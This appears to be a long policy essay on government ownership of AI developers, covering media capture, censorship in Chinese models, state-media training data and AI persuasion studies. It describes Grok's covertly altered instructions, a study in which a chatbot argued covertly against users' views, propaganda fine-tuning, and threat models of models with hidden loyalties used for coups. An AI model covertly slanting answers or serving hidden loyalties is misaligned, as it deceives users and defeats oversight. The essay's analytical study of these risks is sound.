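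In 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. He wanted the money to be purely financial, but he recognised that investors who might fund later rounds could gain some soft power over the company. That influence depends on how badly the company needs more capital, so a fund that received its shares through a tax would have less soft power than a state investor that could offer the next $10 billion.

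American law already has a workable definition of a passive investor for foreigners. Even a small foreign investment in a company with sensitive technology can fall under national-security review if it gives the investor a board seat, an observer at board meetings, access to important technical information or a part in decisions about the technology. Congress could forbid an American public fund from having any of these rights. That would stop officials from using a shareholding to learn what an unreleased model can do, though they could still learn it through a testing agreement.

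### Evidence from state banks and sovereign funds

The bailouts lasted only a few years and involved unusual companies, so they can't show how officials behave when the state owns businesses for decades. Economists have studied that question most closely in banking.

In 2004 Paola Sapienza published a study of individual loan contracts in Italy during the early 1990s, when the state owned a large part of the banking system. To account for differences in their customers, Sapienza compared what state and private banks charged similar companies, and in some cases the same company. State banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less on average, or $4,400 a year on a loan of $1 million. They charged even less where the political party affiliated with the bank was stronger.

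Serdar Dinç looked for political influence in the timing of loans by comparing government-owned and private banks in emerging markets during the 1990s. His 2005 study found that in election years, government-owned banks increased their lending relative to private banks by about 11% of their own total loans. Private banks in the same country faced the same economy, so a boom that coincided with an election can't easily explain the difference.

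An AI developer could do similar favours, such as offering a politically useful customer a discount or early access to a new model, and outsiders might not notice. Sapienza needed thousands of contracts to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point. But politicians had much more control over the Italian state banks, some of whose heads owed their posts to a party, than a 5% shareholder would have over OpenAI. These studies are therefore a better guide to Sanders's controlling stake than to Altman's proposal. The comparison with AI is also weaker because a loan is easier to direct to a marginal district than a chatbot that works the same way everywhere.

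Sovereign wealth funds are closer to what both men have proposed. In a 2013 paper, Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar examined 2,662 investments that 29 such funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their management were more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose share prices were high relative to profits, and those valuations fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers tended to buy into industries with lower valuations, which then rose.

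The association doesn't prove that the politicians caused the poor timing, since countries that put politicians in charge of their funds may differ in other ways. The study also measured what the funds bought, not what they made companies do afterwards. The finding about home investment is the most relevant here, because a fund of American AI shares would start with all its money at home and in one industry.

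### What protects the Norwegian and Alaskan funds

Norway's fund has rules that keep it from controlling companies. It can own at most 10% of the voting shares in almost all listed companies, and it holds about 1.5% of the average listed company. It invests only outside Norway. The finance ministry sets its general rules, and the central bank chooses the investments. The fund normally publishes how it will vote before shareholder meetings.

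A vote at Tesla shows how little control such a holding gives. In November 2025 the Norwegian fund, which owned about 1% of the company, said it would vote against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the vote.

An American fund could copy the 10% cap, which would allow Altman's 5% and rule out Sanders's 50%. It couldn't copy the rule against investing at home and still own American AI companies. Losing that rule is serious, because Norway doesn't regulate Microsoft or buy weapons systems from it the way Washington might. The Norwegian government has little power over the companies in its fund, and much of the pressure falls on Norway instead, as the suspension of its ethics rules showed.

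Alaska's main safeguard protects the money in its Permanent Fund. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution sends at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and allows the principal, or original capital, to be used only for income-producing investments. Legislators can't spend the principal unless voters change the constitution, but they can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary majority vote.

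The dividend comes from those earnings, so Alaskans have fought over it for years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. A state senator sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators must approve the dividend every year, like other spending. The U.S. Senate bill, which cites Alaska as a model, lists the payments per person that resulted from recent fights and changes in oil revenue: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, gives $1,200 for 2026 and notes that the $91 billion fund now also helps pay for the state's budget.

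The record payment of 2022 included a special sum for energy costs and went out a few weeks before an election. Legislators had an electoral motive to pay more, but high oil prices that year also gave them the money to do it. Still, this kind of payment tempts politicians to promise more, and an American AI fund would do the same on a much larger scale.

Congress would struggle to protect a national fund as firmly as Alaska's constitution protects its principal, because a later Congress can repeal an ordinary law. Sanders's bill only authorises the yearly spending, so legislators would still have to vote for the payments. Income from the current federal stakes has even less protection. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, says this income goes back to the government with no use defined in advance.

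Sanders's bill also says that no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. This helps preserve the government's votes in particular companies, even when selling some of the shares would make the fund safer. Alaska's rule instead preserves capital, which managers can move between investments.

### Presidents and the commissioners

The bill would let the president remove the commissioners who vote the fund's shares, but only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after the bill's text came out, the Supreme Court struck down the same wording in the law on the Federal Trade Commission.

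Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of any of these things. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could do so, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's executive power must answer to the president, and that only the power to dismiss them ensures this. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had relied on independent commissions since 1887.

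The decision doesn't automatically cover the proposed AI commission. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in the government's name. The AI commission would mainly manage a fund and vote its shares, and the Supreme Court accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power. The Court also left open an exception for the Federal Reserve, as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The federal government owned a fifth of each of those banks alongside private investors, so supporters of the commission could cite them as a precedent for public shareholding outside the president's full control.

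That argument looks weaker given the purpose of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Congress would direct the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare by voting half the shares of private companies, against the other owners' wishes if necessary. The commission would also be within the Treasury. A court could well decide that this is executive power, and AI developers have no role like the one the early banks played in monetary policy.

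Federal Reserve governors have so far kept more protection from removal. On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Court voted five to four to keep an injunction that stopped Trump from removing Fed governor Lisa Cook. Ballotpedia notes that the Court left open whether Trump could remove Cook for cause, which depends partly on the facts. Congress could place an AI fund under the Federal Reserve to gain this protection, but the exception rests on the Fed's particular history and might not extend to the new job of voting shares in technology companies.

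If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, the bill would still limit the choice of replacements, who would have to come from congressional leaders' lists and win Senate confirmation. But the president could gain influence without replacing anyone. Dismissing one commissioner over a vote would warn the others, and dismissing all the members of the other party would leave the president's allies in charge until someone filled the seats. The commission's appointees to company boards would have little reason to resist.

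The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, for such a body to act. If the AI commission needed five votes out of seven, any decision would need support from outside the largest party, since no party could have more than four members. If the president dismissed the three members outside that party, the remaining four couldn't vote the shares.

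This sort of paralysis is a serious problem for most agencies because nobody enforces the law, but it may be the safest way to fail for a fund whose main danger is political control. The other shareholders would control the companies, and the public would still own half the stock. Sanders would dislike this result because it would put billionaires back in charge.

The bill's disclosure rules also need fixing. They require a yearly report on what each commissioner "serving on the board of directors" of an AI company did there, but another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the requirement would cover nobody, including the representatives who attended the board meetings.

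### Where influence would remain

Non-voting shares avoid most of these problems because they give a president no votes to control. But officials could still favor the company without a vote. The regulatory conflict of interest would remain, and Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a procurement office may also prefer a company in which the government has a stake. A fund spread over many industries would have less reason to protect any one company.

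A large fund could also threaten to sell. If it owned half of a developer, even a rumour of a quick sale could push the share price down and hurt employees whose pay includes shares. Congress could prevent this by fixing a schedule of small sales in advance. The Intel deal also restricts sales. The government could sell nothing for the first year, and after that it can sell only through offerings spread among many investors, so officials can't sell a large block to a friendly buyer.

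The designs below differ in how much extra influence the stake would give officials. Under all of them, officials would keep whatever power they already have through contracts, export controls and other legal orders.

| Design | Cash rights | Control rights | What it leaves open to informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares in many firms and industries | Small share of each firm's returns | None | A general wish for high share prices, with little reason to favour one AI developer |
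| Small voting stakes in many firms, as in Norway | Small share of each firm's returns | Votes, under a 10% cap | Public criticism of managers, and private conversations with them |
| Equal non-voting stakes in the leading AI developers | Share of one industry's returns | None | Leniency towards the industry, obstacles for newcomers and threats to sell |
| One large stake with restricted votes, as at Intel | Large share of one firm's returns | Free votes only in exceptional cases | Officials' efforts to win business for the firm, and frequent contact with its managers |
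| Golden share, as at US Steel | None | Vetoes and one director | Threats to use the veto, which need not appear in any voting record |
| Half of every large AI developer, as in Sanders's bill | Half of each firm's returns | About half the votes and board seats | Private requests from public directors, and presidential threats to dismiss commissioners |
| Majority stake and board seats in one firm, as at General Motors | Most of one firm's returns | Most of the board | Requests from legislators, and managers who guess what officials want |

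## Whether influence over an AI company changes what people are told

David Sacks warned that a government AI would "curate reality". Government ties to an AI company could have that effect only if officials gained influence over the company, the company changed its model's answers, and those answers changed what people believe. No democratic government yet owns a large part of a leading AI developer, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from newspapers, Chinese AI models and experiments with volunteers.

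### What it costs to silence the press

Media capture occurs when a government uses ownership, money or pressure to make news outlets suppress or slant information. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) worked out when a government that can't censor the press will find it worthwhile to buy its silence.

In their model, voters can't tell before an election whether the politician in office is good or bad. If the politician is bad, news outlets may obtain proof of it. The politician can then offer each outlet something in return for hiding the proof, such as cash, a helpful regulation or a favour to another of the owner's businesses. The cost depends on three quantities:

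- *n* is the number of independent outlets.
- *a* is the audience revenue an outlet would earn if it alone reported the story.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is what the government must spend to give an outlet one dollar of benefit. Laws against bribery raise τ, for example, because officials have to use roundabout favours that waste money.

An outlet that refuses the offer while all the others accept will be the only one to run the story. The government therefore has to give every outlet a benefit of *a*, at a cost of τ × *a* per outlet. Silencing all *n* outlets costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the government gains from capture if staying in office is worth more to it than that.

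Suppose that staying in office is worth $500 million to a government, an exclusive story is worth $100 million to an outlet, and τ is 2. Each outlet then costs $200 million to silence. The government would pay $400 million to silence two outlets, but not $600 million to silence three. If there are three, it won't pay any of them, because in this model a single honest report informs every voter.

A public stake could lower τ. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence, unless they have independent governance like the BBC's. Officials who already talk regularly to a company's managers, as they do at Intel, can offer or withhold help without the contact looking unusual. If τ fell from 2 to 1.2, the government could silence four outlets for $480 million, or $120 million each.

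Stakes in every developer could also reduce *n*. Under Senator Sanders's bill, one commission would have directors on every developer's board, so officials might need to win over that commission instead of striking a separate deal with each developer.

Even without owning a stake, a government can more easily reward a company that has many businesses. Besley and Prat point out that the FIAT group, which controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, could gain from limits on Asian car imports. Google and Microsoft similarly have a lot to gain or lose from antitrust cases and government cloud contracts.

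The best evidence on bribe prices comes from Peru in the 1990s, where the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept careful records of his payments. The media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians, which suggests he considered the media the biggest threat to the government.

A newspaper's scoop soon reaches people who don't read that newspaper, but a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. An honest rival therefore protects only its own users, and a government might gain a lot by influencing just the most popular chatbot. Honesty may also bring an AI company less extra revenue than it brings the outlets in this model, because users who can't recognise a slanted answer have no reason to switch.

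On the other hand, chatbots take much of their news from journalists. Even if a government influenced every American AI developer, people could still get the story from newspapers, broadcasters and social media.

Besley and Prat also find that capture becomes more likely when starting a new outlet is expensive. Training a leading AI model costs far more than starting a news website, which suggests that capture is more likely in AI than in online news. But a company that doesn't need the best performance can enter much more cheaply by adapting an open model.

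### State-owned newspapers and broadcasters

Besley and Prat compared 88 countries to test their model. Where the state held at least 30% of the newspaper market, measured among the five biggest papers, the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in countries with more state ownership.

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) used data from 97 countries to compare two theories of why governments own media. One is that state ownership corrects market failures, for instance by informing people whom private outlets neglect. The other is that it undermines political and economic freedom. The data supported the second theory. Their 2001 working paper also found that the harm did not seem to be confined to countries with a state monopoly. That matters for AI because a government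 stake would normally leave private competitors in place.

Neither comparison shows that ownership caused the problems. A ruler willing to jail journalists will probably also want to own the television station, and Besley and Prat say that their figures can't be interpreted causally. Governments also had much more direct control over many of the state-owned outlets than they would have over a company in which they held 5%.

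Public broadcasters in democracies are a better guide to what good rules can do. In *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, Hanretty (2009) compared 36 of them and found that their independence depended on their legal protection and the size of the national market for news. Legal protection makes political interference less likely to work. A large news market encourages more standardised, professional journalism, which gives politicians less reason to interfere. In a later chapter, *Broad picture*, Hanretty judges a broadcaster's independence by how often its chief executive changes, reasoning that politicians who want control will replace the person in charge.

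Hanretty's results suggest that public ownership needn't lead to capture. But the broadcasters that avoided it had legal guarantees written for news organisations, whereas Sanders's bill has no clause protecting the accuracy or neutrality of a model's answers. AI also lacks a settled professional standard for handling politically contested questions, so managers who wanted to resist a minister would have less to appeal to than a news editor does.

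### One percent of a Chinese platform

In China, a state investor can gain power over a company's content by buying a tiny stake. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network similar to X. As at ByteDance, the investor gained the right to name one of three directors. It also gained a veto over certain content decisions, according to Weibo's annual report.

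In early 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator took a similar stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen AI models.

These are the clearest cases of governments using shares to gain power over what a company publishes. A 1% holder with a content veto has more influence over information than a 50% holder with no votes. But it is hard to tell how much power the shares added, because Chinese regulators could already order these companies to delete posts, fine them or close them down. The shares probably help officials step in before a company publishes something they dislike.

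An American golden share with a content veto would face constitutional objections that don't arise in China.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Chinese AI models provide the best evidence that a government can change a chatbot's answers. Here too, regulation matters more than ownership. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release and to uphold "core socialist values".

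Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question 100 times. They chose events and people that the Chinese government was known to censor, along with some less sensitive topics. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused much more often:

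| Model | Country of origin | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| The five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned democracy campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two of the other Chinese models had rates similar to the American ones, so refusals are the more consistent sign of censorship.

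Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese developers simply had different data or customers. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general difference in quality wouldn't explain. They also asked the same questions in English and found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the differences.

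Newer audits have found similar problems. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The US government wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, which could bias CAISI's tests, but Pan and Xu's university study had similar findings.

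The influence also affects answers about other countries. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonian security.

Audits that count only refusals can miss much of this influence. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that many political answers in Chinese sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help instead of refusing. An English-language test would make these models look more open than they are in Chinese.

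### State media in American models

A government can also affect a model without any tie to the company that built it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how state media gets into the text models learn from. In a large public collection of Chinese web pages, 1.64% closely matched articles that the Chinese state had written or selected, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among pages mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied so much of the material.

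They then tested whether this text could change a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy.

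Commercial American models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government if the country had less press freedom. Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests with newer models and put the results on their website.

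*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. A government has more influence over a model in a small language because there is less independent writing to balance state media.

Washington would find it much harder to influence English-language models this way, because private publishers and ordinary users produce so much English text. But this research weakens the idea that keeping the government out of AI companies keeps official views out of their models. A developer could choose its training text more carefully, and a public or private owner could ask it to.

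### American rules on neutral models

American officials have tried to influence models' answers through federal purchasing. The White House order of July 2025 on "woke AI" requires models the government buys to be neutral, but lets developers include a partisan judgement if the user asks for one or can readily see that it is there. A company that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in time may have to pay for removing its model.

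In December, the White House budget office (OMB) followed with detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report biased answers. They must ask sellers for basic documents about how a model works and how it may be used. For more detail, they can ask about the developer's hidden instructions to the model, content filters and tests for political bias. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

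So far, these rules seem fairly mild. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that they don't ban any particular model and mainly require disclosure. Hickok (2026) criticises them in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Agencies may also ask what a developer changed to comply with other governments' rules, but the list of things they may ask about doesn't mention changes made to please federal officials.

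When the budget office restated the neutrality principle, it left out diversity, equity and inclusion, which the order had given as an example of a dogma. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, restored the example in a draft contract clause. That draft would have let the government suspend a system until the seller had fixed any problem to the government's satisfaction, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The agency revised the clause in June, and it was still a proposal in July, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

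It isn't clear whether any of this has changed the answers people get from the public versions of these models. To find out, researchers would need to ask them the same political questions before and after each new rule.

### Grok and its owner

The best-known American cases of political tampering with a chatbot involve a private owner. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was also working for the Trump administration. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company soon removed the instruction. Nobody has shown that the government asked for it.

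In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company started publishing them. In July, after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. Users also noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

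The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI about a week after the Hitler posts. The White House order on neutral AI came out later that month. Its three examples of biased models all involved race or gender, and their bias ran in the opposite political direction from the posts. Officials who define neutrality can overlook a bias that suits them.

Grok's case supports Sanders's complaint that private owners have too much power over what people are told. A few lines of instructions changed the chatbot's answers for all its users, and no law required xAI to tell anyone in advance. Models from Musk's rivals have ideological leanings too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a January 2026 study of 19 models, found ideological differences between models from different regions and also among American models.

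The Grok changes were crude, so the public found out about them quickly. A company that altered a model's training instead of its instructions could produce a slant that was harder to notice and trace.

### How far answers change opinions

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to discuss politics with it. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

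AI moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved them 8 points. AI also increased real donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

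Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This weakens the case for relying on competition to keep chatbots accurate.

However, AI's influence faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, since most people don't use a chatbot for a 14-minute political argument. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly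 tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader set of questions was small and barely detectable. The one open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income briefly, in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mention the topic, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. People who had more of the conversations that mentioned basic income weren't noticeably more persuaded. Users rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the normal chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

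A secret political campaign by a chatbot therefore looks much less powerful than the Hackenburg results alone suggest. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, so opinions about a presidential election would probably be harder to shift. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outside auditors can look for it.

But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and tested one kind of influence for two months. Even a small effect could decide a close vote if enough people used the same chatbot.

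Neither experiment tested hiding bad news, the subject of Besley and Prat's model. When someone asks about a minister, a chatbot can leave out the minister's corruption without having to win an argument or find an opening to raise the subject. Someone who knows nothing about Liu Xiaobo may also accept a false answer more easily than a voter changes their mind about a familiar policy. Omission could be more effective than covert argument, but these results can't show by how much.

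Influence over a developer could also affect open campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could give one side an advantage in political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If officials persuaded the leading developers to have their models refuse to write opposition campaign messages, the opposition would have to use weaker tools. Opponents would notice the refusals, but they might not find a good substitute before the election.

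### Pressure, ownership and the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts what American officials can do to speech, but it protects less against quiet influence over a chatbot than people might expect.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it. It said she had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if Lloyd's cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that putting pressure on a speaker's business partners in this way would be unconstitutional if the claims were true. Officials may still criticise speech and try to persuade companies without threats. But in 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

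The same principle should stop an official from threatening an AI company over its chatbot's political answers, if the company is willing to sue, as Anthropic did over retaliation.

Users would find it harder to sue on their own. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they hadn't shown that officials were likely to cause them further harm. The Court noted that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts. It also rejected a general right to sue over the censorship of other people's speech.

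A chatbot user would face the same problem with less evidence. Someone whose post disappears knows it existed, but someone who gets an incomplete answer may never learn what it would otherwise have included. Developers also change their models constantly for ordinary reasons, so it would be hard to prove that an official caused a particular change.

A public stake usually wouldn't make the company itself subject to the First Amendment. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to display a political advertisement at New York's Pennsylvania Station. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, even though the law that created it said it wasn't a government agency. The Court reached this conclusion because Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue government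 aims, and the government had permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

OpenAI wouldn't meet that test if the government owned 5% of it. The companies covered by Sanders's bill probably wouldn't either, because Congress didn't create them and the public would appoint only half of their directors. Members of the bill's commission would still be government officials, so the First Amendment would apply to them directly. If they ordered a company to suppress criticism of the president, someone could challenge the order, but the challenger would have to prove that it existed.

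If Congress set up a new company to run a public AI model, with a permanent government majority on its board, that company would be much more like Amtrak. Even then, the First Amendment might not require balanced answers. Lebron eventually lost because an appeals court accepted Amtrak's policy of refusing political advertisements on that billboard. Governments are also generally free to express their own views, and a court could treat a state-owned chatbot's answers as government speech. Congress would need to pass a law to guarantee users accurate and politically independent answers, much as legislators have done for the more independent public broadcasters.

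## Whether state ties would concentrate decision-making

David Sacks worried about decisions as well as information. Even without influencing chatbots' answers, a government could gain power over people by using AI to do work that now needs human cooperation, to find and punish opponents, or to earn enough money that it no longer needed taxpayers.

### People who can refuse an order

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders and soldiers held back, and legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law.

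*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove the check that comes from leaders needing other people to carry out their orders. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader who wanted to ignore an election or arrest opponents would need far fewer people to agree.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people to carry it out, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If AI takes over the work of 18 of them and always complies, the chance rises to 81%. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, and one refusal often isn't enough, but the order is still more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to agree.

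Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about models that openly obey one leader, models with hidden loyalties, and powerful abilities that only a few people can use. They warn about the leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state. A chief executive who secretly trained a model to serve the company's leaders, then sold it to the armed forces, might be able to seize power without an army. Keeping the government out of AI companies would not reduce that danger, and might increase it if it also kept inspectors out.

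State ties can concentrate decision-making or help guard against it. A contract that puts one model throughout the armed forces gives more power to whoever controls that model, whether in the White House or at the company. A testing agreement that lets outside experts look for hidden loyalties makes secret tampering harder. Non-voting shares have little effect because they give officials no access to the models.

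The Forethought argument favours several competing AI projects over a single central one. If a government merged the leading developers, a small group would control the most capable systems, and nobody outside it would have comparable systems to detect or resist abuse. Supporters of a single project can reply that it would be easier to protect from theft, wouldn't have to race domestic rivals, and would leave fewer groups able to attempt a takeover. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether rivals would restrain each other, and they might not if one got far ahead. Senator Sanders's bill falls between the two, because it would keep the companies separate but put one commission's representatives on all their boards.

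The safeguards that the three researchers propose are broadly these:

- Developers should train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the head of state and the developer's own executives.
- Outside auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and security rules should stop any one insider from changing a model unnoticed.
- Several institutions should have access to the strongest models, so that no single office has an advantage over all the others.
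- Developers should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using them internally.
- Armed forces should avoid depending on AI systems that one person or one company controls.

Training a model to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the resistance that human officials now provide, but it could conflict with the government's demands as a customer. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an appeals court treated the company's ability to make Claude refuse tasks as part of the security risk. Congress could reduce the conflict by deciding which orders a military model must refuse, instead of leaving the decision to a company or the defence secretary.

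The argument is mostly a forecast. Software can already do a lot of an official's paperwork, but arresting a crowd or holding a parliament building would take large numbers of robots or drones. The risk will probably come sooner in agencies that exercise power through paperwork, such as those that pay benefits, issue visas and cancel contracts.

### Decisions that agencies already give to AI

American agencies now use AI in all three kinds of work. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer in the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool that used OpenAI's models to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that June that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, got the value of some contracts badly wrong and flagged more than 2,000. Veterans Affairs said its own staff reviewed contracts before ending them.

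That review matters, but using the tool had already shifted part of the decision from contracting officers to Lavingia. The officers, spread across a large department, would have disagreed about which work was essential. Lavingia's instructions applied one person's definition to all of it, and the reviewers started from the resulting list.

In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The companies receive a share of the money they save. Any refusal has to be decided by a qualified clinician, but this protects patients less if the clinician doesn't have time to disagree with the software, and the clinician's employer earns more from refusals.

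In immigration, the same kind of tool can affect political speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The next month, Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help choose whom to deport. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The case concerned the policy rather than the software, but it shows that a court can still stop officials after AI has made their searches easier.

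The government was a customer in each of these cases and did not need shares in the supplier. People still made the final decision in most of them, so the cases are weak evidence that AI has replaced officials who might refuse orders. They are better evidence that AI lets a small team at the top influence thousands of decisions that used to begin at lower levels.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

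The best evidence on AI and political control comes from Chinese cities. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial-recognition AI helps the government suppress unrest, and whether suppressing unrest helps the companies that sell the technology. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Among the contracts, they identified those for facial recognition that police and other security agencies had awarded.

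Places with more unrest bought more of the technology in the following three months. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts in a quarter, against an average of 1.7.

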